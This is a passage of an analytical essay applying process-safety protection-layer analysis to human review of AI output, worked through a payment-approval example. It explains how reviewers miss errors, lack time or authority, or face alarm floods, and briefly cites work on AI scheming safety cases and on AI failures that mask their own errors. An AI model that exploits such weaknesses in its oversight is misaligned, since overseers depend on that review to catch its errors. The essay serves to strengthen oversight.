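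A company could credit the comparison with the register and claim nothing for the general reading. How much this is worth depends on how many errors the comparison can reveal. Let w be the share of wrong outputs that fall outside the specified checks, and m the chance that the reviewer misses an error that falls inside them. With no credit for the rest, the chance M of missing an error of any kind is:

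M = w + (1 − w) × m

If the clerk misses 5 per cent of the specified errors, and 30 per cent of all errors are of other kinds, M = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. The review stops about two-thirds of the errors, and this threefold reduction earns no credit in LOPA. For M to fall to 0.1 with the same clerk, no more than about 5 per cent of errors could be of other kinds. Even if the clerk caught every specified error, M would stay above 0.1 if the specified checks left out more than a tenth of all errors.

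The company will struggle to estimate w because it cannot list errors it has not foreseen. Language models make this harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, notes that AI systems in open-ended settings can fail in ways that mask the error in their output. Sampling afterwards gives some idea of w, but only for errors exposed by a second look or later evidence, such as a complaint from a supplier who never received the money.

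### Rare demands and continuous work

A PFD suits a layer that is seldom needed. In the tank example, the gauge sticks once in ten years, so an operator who fails one time in ten would fail to stop the transfer once in a hundred years.

Now suppose the clerk reviews 50,000 payments a year and one in 1,000 is wrong, which leaves 50 errors to find. If the clerk also misses one in ten, five wrong payments go out every year. The failure probability is 0.1 in both cases, but the clerk faces 500 times as many demands.

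For continuous work of this kind, the rate of errors let through is a more useful measure:

errors let through a year = outputs a year × chance that an output is wrong × chance that the reviewer misses the error

Process engineers already treat human errors that start accidents in a similar way, as with the fuel sent to the wrong tank.

The company needs the yearly rate as well as the PFD to judge whether the review is good enough. If it can tolerate one wrong payment in ten years, it has to cut the rate from 50 a year to 0.1, a 500-fold reduction. A clerk who catches nine errors in ten provides a tenfold reduction. The remaining fiftyfold reduction has to come from an AI system that makes fewer errors or from other layers.

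If the company doubles its payments to 100,000 a year and the analyst leaves the clerk's PFD at 0.1, the yearly number of wrong payments that get through still rises from five to ten. The clerk also has half as long to read each payment, so the chance of missing an error probably rises too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises the same concern about the volume of AI output, and a fixed PFD would hide the problem.

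Continuous work is also harder on a person's attention. The clerk sees 999 correct payments for each wrong one. In PII's method for estimating human error, analysts multiply the error rate by 5 for a very simple, boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes. A clerk who would otherwise miss 2 per cent of errors would then miss 10 per cent, the highest failure rate that can still earn credit in LOPA. PII designed this multiplier for industrial tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect on someone who reads AI output.

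Reviewing only flagged outputs can be either kind of work. If the software flags two payments a month, the clerk's job resembles answering an alarm, and a PFD describes it reasonably well. If it flags 50 payments a day and nearly all are correct, the work is continuous again. In live supervision, the clerk watches continuously but seldom needs to act, so the analyst has to consider both how often the system goes wrong and how well the clerk watches during long periods without errors.

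### How engineers credit a checker

Most AI review is more like what HSE calls cross-checking at fuel depots than like an operator responding to an alarm. Before a transfer, someone may confirm that the right valves are open, measure the level in the tank, and calculate how much room is left. During the transfer, someone may compare the filling rate with what they expect, or measure the level again in case the gauge has stuck.

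HSE's guidance on LOPA allows analysts to credit a cross-check either by reducing the frequency of the initiating event or by including the check in a protection layer, depending on the circumstances. With the first method, if staff send fuel to the wrong tank 0.1 times a year and a second person catches half of these mistakes, the frequency falls to 0.05 a year. Chambers, who helped develop the guidance, describes cross-checks simply as independent protection layers. Either way, the check must be independent, effective and auditable, like any other layer.

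Many ordinary checks fail these conditions. When operators check their own work, the analyst treats the check as part of their basic reliability and normally gives it no separate credit. A habitual check with no formal procedure does not count either, because it may change or stop unnoticed. A written procedure is not a layer by itself, since it cannot detect a hazard or act on one. The LOPA team also has to find out what the checker actually does, because the procedure may call for a visual check of a valve while the checker just asks a colleague whether it is closed.

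HSE then has the analyst explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person did not. The answer can differ for each type of error, and HSE works through three that can occur when someone opens a valve by hand. Each has a counterpart in the payment example:

| Error with the valve | Why the checker may miss it | Counterpart in AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the valve | Finishing the task is what prompts the check, so nobody asks for one | The AI system never prepares a payment that is due, so the clerk has nothing to read |
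| Someone opens the wrong valve | The checker learns which valve to inspect from the person who opened it, or from the same faulty document | The clerk compares the payment with the same wrong invoice that the AI system used |
| Someone opens the right valve only partway | The checker sees nothing that the first person did not see | The amount is slightly wrong, and nothing on the clerk's screen shows it |

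The clerk may read every payment carefully and still miss all three. More staff or more time would not help with the missing payment or the wrong invoice. The clerk would need a separate list of what the company owes, or a copy of the invoice directly from the supplier.

HSE ranks checks by how much the checker depends on the person whose work is being checked. Dependence is "complete" if nobody can justify why the checker would find the error, and "low" if the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to reveal such errors. The levels in between cover checkers who have some link to that person or are likely to make the same mistake. HSE gives no error probabilities for these levels because it wants a specialist to determine and justify each one. If the company has doubts or cannot justify the figure, it should claim no credit for the check.

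HSE names two methods that specialists can use, HEART and the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP comes from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, from Sandia National Labs. The handbook gives analysts a method for identifying possible human errors in nuclear plant tasks and estimating their probability. It is also meant to help users recognise equipment, practices and written procedures that make errors likely. HSE refers analysts to it for dependence between failures as well. An analyst who used one of its probabilities for a clerk reading AI output would have to explain why the clerk's task is comparable to a nuclear plant task.

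For the same reason, a company can't assume that a reviewer has the PFD of 0.1 that analysts use for operator response to alarms. An operator responding to an alarm already knows that something may be wrong.

Hospital research shows that a mandatory check can be far from independent. The consultancy Human Reliability summarises the research in *checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024). Westbrook and colleagues studied a policy that required two nurses to check certain medicines. Nurses complied more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made an independent second check in only 1 per cent of administrations. The researchers found no significant association between mandatory double checks and medication errors. Since almost none of the checks were independent, the result is weak evidence of how well an independent check would work. The study does show that a company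 can't use compliance with a review policy as evidence of a low PFD.

Some of the obstacles that came up in Milic and colleagues' focus groups with intensive-care nurses were practical. The layout of the unit made it hard to find a second checker, the computer systems had limitations, and other tasks competed for the nurses' time. Routine checks also led to complacency. A company that asks staff to approve AI output all day could run into most of these obstacles.

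Bridges and colleagues suggest using equipment where a human error would have unacceptable consequences. Their list of error-prevention layers includes keys that staff can remove only after closing a valve, with a PFD of 0.01, and a swinging pipe elbow that can connect to only one line at a time, with a PFD of 0.001. A hand-held bar-code reader, which confirms that someone has visited each device in the right order, has a PFD between 1 and 0.1. They suggest that figure could improve if the control system, rather than a person, confirmed each critical step.

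The list contains no human checkers, but this is weak evidence against them because the paper's purpose was to list measures beyond administrative controls. The devices on the list have clear counterparts in software. For example, a payment system that refuses any account missing from the supplier register prevents one specified error whether or not the clerk is paying attention.

HSE also mentions that people may take less care with work they know somebody will check. An AI system does not do this, but the people who choose and configure it might accept more errors because a clerk will read the output. The company would then have more errors to catch, and the benefit of the clerk would be smaller than expected from the PFD.

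### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, broadly those whose uses could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes this oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Under Article 14, developers must design a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

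These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The two articles share several subjects with the conditions for crediting an operator, including competence and training. An overseer with the authority to stop the system has part of what LOPA requires for the action, and one who understands the system's limits is better able to detect an error. But neither article sets a minimum time for a decision, a maximum rate of missed errors, or a test of how many errors the overseer catches. An organisation could therefore appoint a trained overseer with full authority and still not know whether they catch half the errors or nine-tenths of them.

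*Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes a standard closer to LOPA's, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

### Is LOPA too simple for AI?

Chambers told a conference in 2016 that LOPA is "not well suited to complex systems". LOPA requires independence between the layers and the process control system, but complex systems tend to have significant dependence. Operators are a particular problem because the same person often controls the process and responds when something goes wrong. Chambers asks what happens if the operator uses a valve that belongs to another layer, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor, or has other demands on their time. LOPA does not cover these possibilities, so HSE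 considers them itself and refuses the credit in each case.

A reviewer of AI output could easily fail on all three. In the payment example, the clerk might reject payments through the same software that makes them, rely on information that the AI system selected, and have invoices of their own to process.

Researchers who apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI raise a related problem. This larger family of methods estimates how likely a chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the classical form assumes that engineers can broadly identify and specify the ways a system will fail. That assumption works for equipment with well-understood parts, but the method is a poor fit for AI systems with opaque decision logic unless analysts adapt it significantly.

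*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a way to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems. It notes that this is difficult because AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to interpret, and because analysts have to consider effects on society as well as technical failures. It still argues that structured estimates allow some reasoned analysis under great uncertainty. LOPA is harder to adapt because it follows one cause to one consequence and treats every layer as independent. The very low accident probability in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* is open to objection on these grounds.

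The objection is strong against the numbers that LOPA would produce for AI review, but weaker against the conditions for credit. A clerk who sees only the invoice that misled the AI system has no way to discover that the invoice is wrong, however complex the system is. An analyst can establish this by watching the clerk work, and can refuse the credit without estimating a probability.

The conditions are more reliable as grounds for refusing credit than for granting a particular amount. A clerk may have time, training and a separate source of information and still face errors that nobody has specified.

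Chambers uses LOPA in much this way. He wants companies to study the operator's task in detail, estimate the error probability with a tool such as HEART, and enter the result in the LOPA. HSE may reject a claim if it cannot verify the evidence well. Chambers also warns that focusing on a number for human reliability can distract from finding barriers against the errors people might make. He notes that some studies go wrong because the team works at a desk without knowing how operators really do the job.

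*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly argues that tests of a model at one point in time cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. The developer also needs assurance about its processes and organisation. For human review, that would include records of what reviewers check, how many outputs they read and which errors they miss.

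## Does the person have the time and the means to stop the harm?

An operator's correct decision gives no protection if the tank overflows before the valve closes. Engineers therefore compare the time the process allows with the time the person needs. They also check that the person is physically able and permitted to act.

### How long the process allows

Process safety time is the time from the deviation to the harmful event if nobody intervenes. The operator can use only part of it, the maximum allowable response time (MART). MART starts when the process reaches the alarm limit and ends at the last moment when a response can still prevent the harm. Bridges and colleagues calculate MART from the behaviour of the process alone, so that nobody can lengthen it by being optimistic about the operator.

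Suppose staff are meant to stop filling our petrol tank when the level is 60 cm below the rim, but the gauge sticks and the level keeps rising by 1 cm a minute. The petrol would reach the rim in 60 minutes, which is the process safety time. The separate alarm sounds when the level is 30 cm below the rim, so the MART is 30 minutes.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, give the general calculation, which they used at the engineering contractor Amec Foster Wheeler:

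time available = (value at which harm occurs − value at the alarm limit) ÷ rate of change

For the tank, this is 30 cm ÷ 1 cm a minute = 30 minutes. The exact value at which a vessel would fail is often unclear, so they treat its design limit as the point at which harm occurs. They then check the estimate with a simulation of the plant, because pressure or temperature may not rise at a steady rate.

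Akintoye and Harrow call the result the process safety time, although they count it from the alarm limit and the IEC 61511 definition they quote counts from the original failure. If the gauge stuck five hours before the level reached the alarm limit, the IEC 61511 figure would be five hours longer, but the operator could not have used that time because they did not yet know about the failure. An analyst who takes a process safety time from someone else's study needs to know which event it was counted from.

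### What has to fit inside it

The test itself is a sum:

detection time + decision time + action time ≤ MART

Detection is quick when an alarm sounds in a staffed control room, but it can take hours when staff have to find the problem themselves. If operators walk round the plant every four hours, Bridges and colleagues set the detection time at four hours or more, since the fault may begin just after someone has passed. If staff rely on laboratory samples, detection takes at least one sampling interval, plus the time to transport, queue and analyse the sample and report the result.

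PII fixed its allowances for the decision at five and ten minutes because assessors' estimates varied too much. Ideally, the operator can open the troubleshooting guide with one click on the control screen. But *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) warns that operators often have no time to consult a procedure once the alarm sounds, so they must practise until the response is automatic.

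At least two senior operators and a senior process engineer estimate the action time, assuming the diagnosis is correct. The time the equipment takes also counts, because our tank is not safe until the flow stops. A valve that takes three minutes to close uses three minutes of the MART.

The table shows the test for the tank at two pumping rates. The operator takes seven minutes to walk to the valve, which then takes three minutes to close.

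| | Normal pumping rate | Doubled pumping rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in level | 1 cm a minute | 2 cm a minute |
| MART | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Decision | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Action | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Result | Passes with 14 minutes to spare | Fails by 1 minute |

The alarm, the operator and the valve are the same in both columns, so a company that speeds up its deliveries can lose the credit without changing any of them.

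Because the response takes a minute too long, PII's rules no longer let the company justify the credit by expert judgement alone. The company may still test the response, shorten it, redesign the process or install an automatic layer that acts faster. A test might well succeed here, because Bridges and colleagues say the decision normally takes less than a minute for the kind of alarm a site would allow in LOPA. At that speed, our operator would finish within 12 minutes.

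Drills at three companies also suggest that the fixed allowances are cautious. Across 12 alarms, operators averaged between 2.2 and 7.0 minutes, depending on the alarm, against MARTs of 10 to 30 minutes, and everyone finished in time. Each drill began when someone handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the times exclude the time needed to notice it.

### How many minutes are enough?

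Organisations add different margins to this test.

| Source | Time required |
|---|---|
| PII | MART of no more than half the process safety time. MART of over 10 minutes for work in the plant, or over 5 minutes for work done entirely from the control room. Calculation or testing if the operator has less than 15 minutes in all. |
| CCPS, as Bridges and colleagues report it | Enough time for the person to do the task |
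| EEMUA 191, as Akintoye and Harrow report it | At least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm credited as a layer |
| INERIS | No fixed minimum. The response has to suit the speed of the accident and takes much less time than the accident if the barrier is to keep its full score. |

EEMUA 191 is the alarm guide of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* is less specific. It advises companies to set alarm levels so that operators have time to complete the response before the situation escalates.

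PII's half-time rule makes most sense as a reserve: a company should plan to finish the response within half of the time available, in case its estimate of the process is wrong. Taken literally, the rule could disqualify an alarm for sounding earlier. If the company moved the tank's alarm to 40 cm below the rim, the operator would have 20 minutes at the doubled pumping rate instead of 15, but the alarm would break the rule because MART would then be two-thirds of the process safety time.

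PII's minimums are also hard to reconcile with its decision allowances. A control-room response with a MART of six minutes meets the five-minute minimum, but a five-minute decision leaves only one minute for detection and action together. In the plant, a complex decision would use ten of the eleven minutes. A site could justify either response only by calculation or drills, which PII's 15-minute threshold already requires.

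EEMUA's minimum rules out many more alarms. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, a petrochemical. In the first, a compressor's discharge temperature rose from an alarm limit of 80°C towards a design limit of 120°C. In the second, the pressure in a distillation column rose from 0.9 to 5.3 bar above atmospheric pressure. In the third, the liquid at the bottom of the column drained from 20 to 5 per cent of the available volume. All three alarms left the operator well under 20 minutes, so none qualified as a safety layer. The time available depends on how fast the process moves from the alarm limit to the danger point, as well as on the gap between them.

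### How INERIS judges the margin

INERIS works through a chemical reactor that can overheat out of control. The operator has at most ten minutes to flood it with water from a tank on the floor above. INERIS compares two ways of monitoring the reaction:

- In the first, the operator reads a temperature curve and works out how fast the temperature is rising. The response takes about six minutes on optimistic assumptions, and the barrier gets no credit.
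- In the second, the control system calculates the rate and sounds an alarm. The operator needs up to two minutes to return to the control station and three to reach the valve, past drums and sacks of raw materials. The response takes at most five minutes and keeps a tenfold credit.

INERIS considers the six minutes alone enough to remove the credit, although the first arrangement has other weaknesses too. The six minutes were a best case, since the operator might be away from the reactor, whereas the five minutes were a worst case, so the two judgements do not imply a cut-off between five and six minutes. An analyst has to compare MART with the slow end of the range of response times, not with an average from drills.

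In another example, a watchman checks for fires beside a tank of liquefied gas. A firewall protects the tank for two hours. The watchman passes every 90 minutes and needs a few minutes to start the extinguishing system, so the response can take about 95 minutes. That is within the two hours, but INERIS gives the response no credit because the remaining 25 minutes put the watchman under strong pressure.

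At the end of the example, the company reduces the watchman's other duties and makes him record each pass, and the working group then raises the barrier's credit to a hundredfold. These changes make a late round less likely, but they do not shorten the 95 minutes. Under the standard INERIS applied a few lines earlier, the time pressure should still count against the barrier.

INERIS also adds response times together when one layer starts only after another has failed, so two responses that each fit within MART may together exceed it. If an operator spends 12 minutes trying to stop the tank's flow from the control room before sending a colleague to the valve, the colleague has 18 of the original 30 minutes left.

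### What hurry does to the error rate

People also make more mistakes when time is short, so the company may lose the credit even if the response fits within MART. In PII's method for calculating a PFD, analysts multiply the error rate by 10 if the operator has only about two-thirds of the normal time. An operator who normally fails 2 per cent of the time would then fail 20 per cent of the time, too often for the company to get credit. If the operator has more than twice the normal time, and more than 20 minutes, analysts reduce the error rate to between a half and a tenth of its normal value.

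PII's ten-minute decision allowance comes from THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook. The handbook includes a curve that relates the time available to the chance of a wrong diagnosis. Bridges and colleagues summarise it as a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis with 10 minutes and a 99 per cent chance with 40. An analyst who wants credit for a longer time should read the value from the curve itself, because the two-point summary omits the conditions attached to each value.

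The ten-minute point also falls short of supporting a PFD of 0.1, because a 10 per cent chance of misdiagnosis uses up the whole allowance. If the operator then makes a mistake with the valve 2 per cent of the time, the response fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118, before counting alarm failures. The tenfold credit therefore depends on choosing alarms that are easier to diagnose than the faults behind the 10 per cent figure. PII's claim that the decision usually takes less than a minute is consistent with this, but the site has to show that its own alarms are easier to diagnose.

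### Reaching the valve and being allowed to close it

The tank operator's ten minutes to act are enough only if the operator can find, reach and turn the valve. Bridges and colleagues ask whether the person is strong enough to close a manual valve. Some valves need a special wrench for extra leverage, and the operator has to know where it is.

Poor equipment can remove the credit even when there is plenty of time. PII multiplies the error rate by 10 if the right device is hard to find, and by 20 if the controls are misleading, such as a round valve handle that faces away from the worker. If our operator would make a mistake once in 100 attempts with a good valve, a misleading one raises the rate to one in five.

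The response must not endanger the operator either. PII requires the person to be safe by the end of MART, so the time includes walking to the valve and back. If our operator needs four minutes to get clear of the tank, the total rises from 16 minutes to 20. INERIS includes the time to put on a protective suit or breathing apparatus, and asks whether the controls are placed where people can use them without being exposed. In the watchman example, the button for the extinguishing system has to remain reachable and protected during the fire.

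If the control-room operator can close a remotely operated valve with one button, the action takes three minutes and nobody has to approach the tank. With one minute for detection and five for the decision, the response takes nine minutes and passes even at the doubled pumping rate. The operator should also be able to see that the valve has closed, because PII does not accept a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone without feedback that the action has worked.

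Getting permission also takes time. If our operator has to phone a manager before stopping a delivery, and the manager takes 15 minutes to answer, the response takes 31 minutes instead of 16, which exceeds the 30-minute limit.

INERIS gives an example that avoids most of this delay. Before heating a reactor, an operator measures the acidity of the mixture. If it is outside the safe range, a foreman has to approve emptying the reactor, but the operator can leave the heating off without approval, and the mixture is safe in the meantime. A company can therefore keep expensive decisions with managers, provided that the person on the spot has the authority to hold the process in a safe state.

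### When AI output waits for approval

The clerk who approves supplier payments before release is in a similar position to the operator measuring acidity. No payment leaves the company until the clerk acts, so there is no physical deadline. INERIS applies no response-time test to this kind of check, but requires it to happen before the dangerous activity starts.

The clerk's workload sets a limit instead. Suppose the clerk can review payments for six hours a day, 220 days a year. That is 1,320 hours for 50,000 payments, or about 95 seconds each. If a proper check against the invoice and the supplier register takes three minutes, the clerk can check only 26,400 payments, or 53 per cent of the total.

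Let c be the share of payments that get a proper check, and m the chance of missing an error during one. If the clerk approves the rest unread, the chance of missing an error is:

M = 1 − c × (1 − m)

With c = 0.53 and m = 0.05, M is about 0.5, so about half the errors get through even though the clerk is very good at the task. If the number of payments doubles, c falls to 0.26 and M rises to about 0.75. To reach an M of 0.1, the company would need proper checks on about 95 per cent of payments, which would take nearly two clerks at the original volume.

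In practice, the clerk may hurry through every payment instead of skipping some, which makes the effect on M harder to predict. INERIS's scoring rules address this problem by giving a human barrier no credit if the company has not given the task a proper place in the person's workload, or if the person may see it as less important than other duties. For AI review, the analyst can start by comparing the hours the checks need with the hours the company has assigned.

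Waiting can also create a deadline. Suppliers complain about late payments, and colleagues ask why the queue is so long. Some approval systems might release an item automatically if nobody responds within a set time. The safe state then lasts only until the timer runs out, so the company still has to apply the MART test.

### What flat revert rates can tell us

Software companies can face the same workload problem. Developers propose a change by submitting a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before merging it into the shared code. Suppose a company's developers start using AI and submit twice as many pull requests, but reviewers still merge the same share of them, and developers still revert, or undo, merged changes at the same rate.

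The flat revert rate is some evidence against a collapse in quality. If reviewers had started approving many changes that immediately broke the software, developers would probably have had to revert a larger share of merged changes. But if developers merge twice as many changes and the rate stays the same, they also revert twice as many. A team that used to merge 100 changes a month and revert two would now merge 200 and revert four.

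A revert rate is also a poor measure of the errors that reviewers miss. It counts only faults that someone later notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. Developers may instead fix a fault with a further change, and a security weakness can go unnoticed for years. The rate also depends on the quality of the code as well as the review, so it can stay the same while the review becomes much weaker. This would happen if AI-assisted changes contained half as many serious faults but reviewers missed twice the share of them.

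The flat merge rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers could accept the same share of changes as before whether they read every change carefully or had stopped reading closely. To find the PFD of the review, a company would have to know how many faulty changes reached the reviewers and how many of those they stopped.

### When an AI system acts at once

When an AI agent acts without waiting for approval, its supervisor again has limited time to stop the harm, as an operator does in a physical process. If the payment system sends money immediately and the company cannot recall it, the MART for that payment is zero, and no amount of training or attention lets a supervisor prevent the loss. If the bank holds each payment for 20 seconds, the MART is 20 seconds, far below PII's five-minute minimum for a control-room response.

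A supervisor can still limit the damage from a repeated error. If the system makes one wrong payment every two seconds and the supervisor takes 12 minutes to notice, decide and press stop, 360 wrong payments go out before the system stops. Stopping it then may be very valuable, but an analyst could credit the supervisor's response only against a loss larger than 360 payments.

The company can create time by delaying the harmful step. If it holds all flagged payments for an hour, the supervisor has up to an hour to respond, which is ample for a 12-minute response. The company could also let the agent prepare a whole batch and release it only after review, so that the supervisor is again approving actions rather than supervising them live. If the work can't be delayed, the protection must come from software that acts as fast as the agent, such as a limit on the amount or a block on unknown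 accounts. Process engineers also rely on automatic protection when a process moves too fast for its operators.

### Can the reviewer reject, undo or halt?

The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to override or stop a high-risk system, but a stop button does not show that a reviewer can prevent a particular harm. Rejecting a payment before release prevents the loss, while halting the system prevents only later losses. Reversing a payment depends on the bank and the recipient, and may fail. For each error, an analyst would have to determine which of these actions the reviewer can take in time.

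The reviewer's authority needs the same scrutiny as the tank operator's. A clerk may need the finance director's approval to hold a payment, and the director may be in a meeting. The delay does no harm if the payment waits for the director's answer, but if the payment goes out as scheduled, the director's response time counts against MART.

Rejecting payments can also use up the time the clerk needs for other reviews. Suppose approving a payment takes one click, while rejecting it takes ten minutes of forms and messages. A clerk who rejects five payments in every 100 spends 50 minutes on the rejections. The company allows 95 seconds per payment, or 158 minutes for all 100, so the rejections take up nearly a third of the time. The clerk then has to read the rest faster or fall behind, and can avoid both by approving doubtful payments. A plant would similarly discourage operators from using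 a stop button if it blamed them for every delivery they interrupted.

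## What counts as a clear indication that something is wrong?

The tank operator's 30 minutes begin when the petrol reaches the alarm limit, whether or not the operator notices. The operator can lose some of that time working out a vague message or finding the alarm on a screen full of others. Engineers therefore examine the quality of the signal before they credit the response. A person who reviews AI output often gets no signal that something is wrong.

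### One alarm, one response

The International Society of Automation's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) supports ISA-18.2, the American standard on which IEC 62682 builds. Under both standards, an alarm must require a timely response. HSE adds that every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response.

The tank's separate high-level alarm passes this test, because it has one meaning and one response, which is to stop the transfer. An alarm labelled "tank fault" that also sounded for a lost signal would fail, because the operator would have to find out what it meant before acting.

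In a review called rationalisation, a company team confirms that each alarm is needed and records its cause, its consequence, the corrective action and the time available. Stauffer and colleagues advise showing operators only part of this record during an event, mainly what is unusual about the alarm and how to confirm that it is real, because information a trained operator already knows distracts.

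The team also gives each alarm a priority, based on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will come. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, suggests that about 80 per cent of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If half are high priority, the label no longer helps the operator decide which to answer first.

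The response ends only when the operator has checked that it worked. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering lists this check as the last of five steps, after detecting the alarm, investigating it, deciding what to do and doing it. At our tank, the operator needs to see that the level has stopped rising. A light that shows only that someone pressed the "close" button is not enough, because the valve may have stuck.

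### How many alarms can one person answer?

A good alarm can still go unanswered if it arrives among many others. IChemE Safety Centre collects the limits from IEC 62682, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, stable plant | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | up to 10 (IEC and ISA) | up to 20 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
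| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | up to 2.5% | more than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, which have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | under 5 (IEC and ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | up to 20 | more than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

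The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before the next alarm. That is about 150 alarms a day, and Chemical Engineering describes twice that number as the most a person can manage. According to its *Facts at your Fingertips*, people can answer ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

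Another article in Chemical Engineering says these limits still need to be validated by research on operator performance, and advises sites to survey their own operators and study their own alarm floods. The limits also do not translate directly into a PFD. exida points out that ISA-18.2 does not specifically address crediting an operator's response as a protection layer.

A conference paper, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), does connect the two. It recommends a PFD of at least 0.5 if a company has not rationalised its alarms or has not shown that their performance is acceptable by the ISA-18.2 measures. In the tank example, a PFD of 0.5 would raise the calculated frequency to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 overflows a year, five times the target. The paper also says that removing the credit altogether may sometimes be more appropriate. LOPA's minimum of a tenfold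 risk reduction would require that anyway.

Long-run averages can also obscure how an alarm system performs during an upset. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target for alarm floods and still be in a flood throughout a serious upset. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators have little need for alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets.

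### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid that should have left through the valve ended up in the flare system, where a pipe broke.

HSE reports that staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the preceding five hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, according to HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000). That is 25 a minute, while the usual threshold for an alarm flood is about one a minute.

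The operators had five hours, many times longer than any minimum response time engineers set for an alarm, but they lacked a usable indication of what was wrong. Their screens showed the wrong valve position, the control graphics gave no overview of the process, and HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made their response less effective. HSE also criticised the maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarms were therefore one cause among several, and we cannot tell from this case how the same operators would have done with fewer.

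Filtering alone would probably not have solved the problem. Stauffer and colleagues suggest automatically suppressing low-priority alarms during a flood, which should remove about 80 per cent of the alarms if the priorities are set correctly. If that had worked perfectly at Milford Haven, 55 alarms would have remained in 11 minutes, still about five times the flood threshold. They also describe state-based alarming, in which the control system suppresses alarms that are expected in the plant's current state. For instance, low temperature and low flow are normal once a unit has shut down and need no alarm.

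### When alarms are often false

Operators also lose trust in an alarm that often sounds for no reason. Stauffer and colleagues say that a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent is enough to make operators stop relying on a system, though they don't describe the evidence for that figure. They call slow responses to such a system rational, because each response takes time from other work. They argue that neither training nor discipline will change this behaviour, so the company has to remove the false alarms.

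Signal detection theory treats each response to an alarm as a judgement under uncertainty. How well a person judges depends on how different a true signal looks from the background noise, a distance written D′, and on the person's criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before they act. A stricter criterion produces fewer needless responses but more missed alarms. Operators set their criterion partly from experience, so one who has answered twenty false alarms will want more evidence before acting on the next alarm.

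If D′ is small, no criterion works well. An operator who acts on everything wastes effort and may cause needless shutdowns, while one who waits for certainty misses real trouble. Better sensors, less clutter and a display that helps the operator confirm an alarm all increase D′, whereas telling people to pay attention mostly changes the criterion.

### Sensor, alarm, person and valve

Even a clear alarm is only part of the layer, and the earlier calculation for the alarm equipment and the operator extends to every part. If each probability assumes that the previous parts have worked, then:

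chance that the layer works = sensor × alarm × person × final device

At Buncefield, the operator never got the chance to respond. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that a failed level sensor kept the high-level alarm silent, and that a separate switch then failed too, so neither its alarm nor its automatic shut-off worked.

The same paper calculates what the hardware contributes. The sensor, logic, display and final device together had a PFD of 0.045 with ordinary control equipment and 0.024 with equipment built to a safety integrity level. Combining those figures with different assumptions about the operator gives:

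| Hardware | Operator fails | Calculation | PFD of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 time in 10 | 1 − 0.955 × 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Safety-rated | 1 time in 10 | 1 − 0.976 × 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary | 1 time in 20 | 1 − 0.955 × 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, with two people who must both act | 1 time in 20 each | 1 − 0.955 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.14 |

Better hardware does not make up for an operator who fails one time in ten. The last row reflects Logerot's point that some responses need two people to act correctly. He also warns that staff may have disabled the alarm or shelved it (silenced it temporarily). Shelving it for 5 per cent of the time has the same effect as requiring a second person.

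### A flag in front of a reviewer

The same calculation applies when a person reviews only the AI output that software has flagged. Suppose the software flags 80 per cent of harmful outputs, and the reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the harmful ones it flags:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

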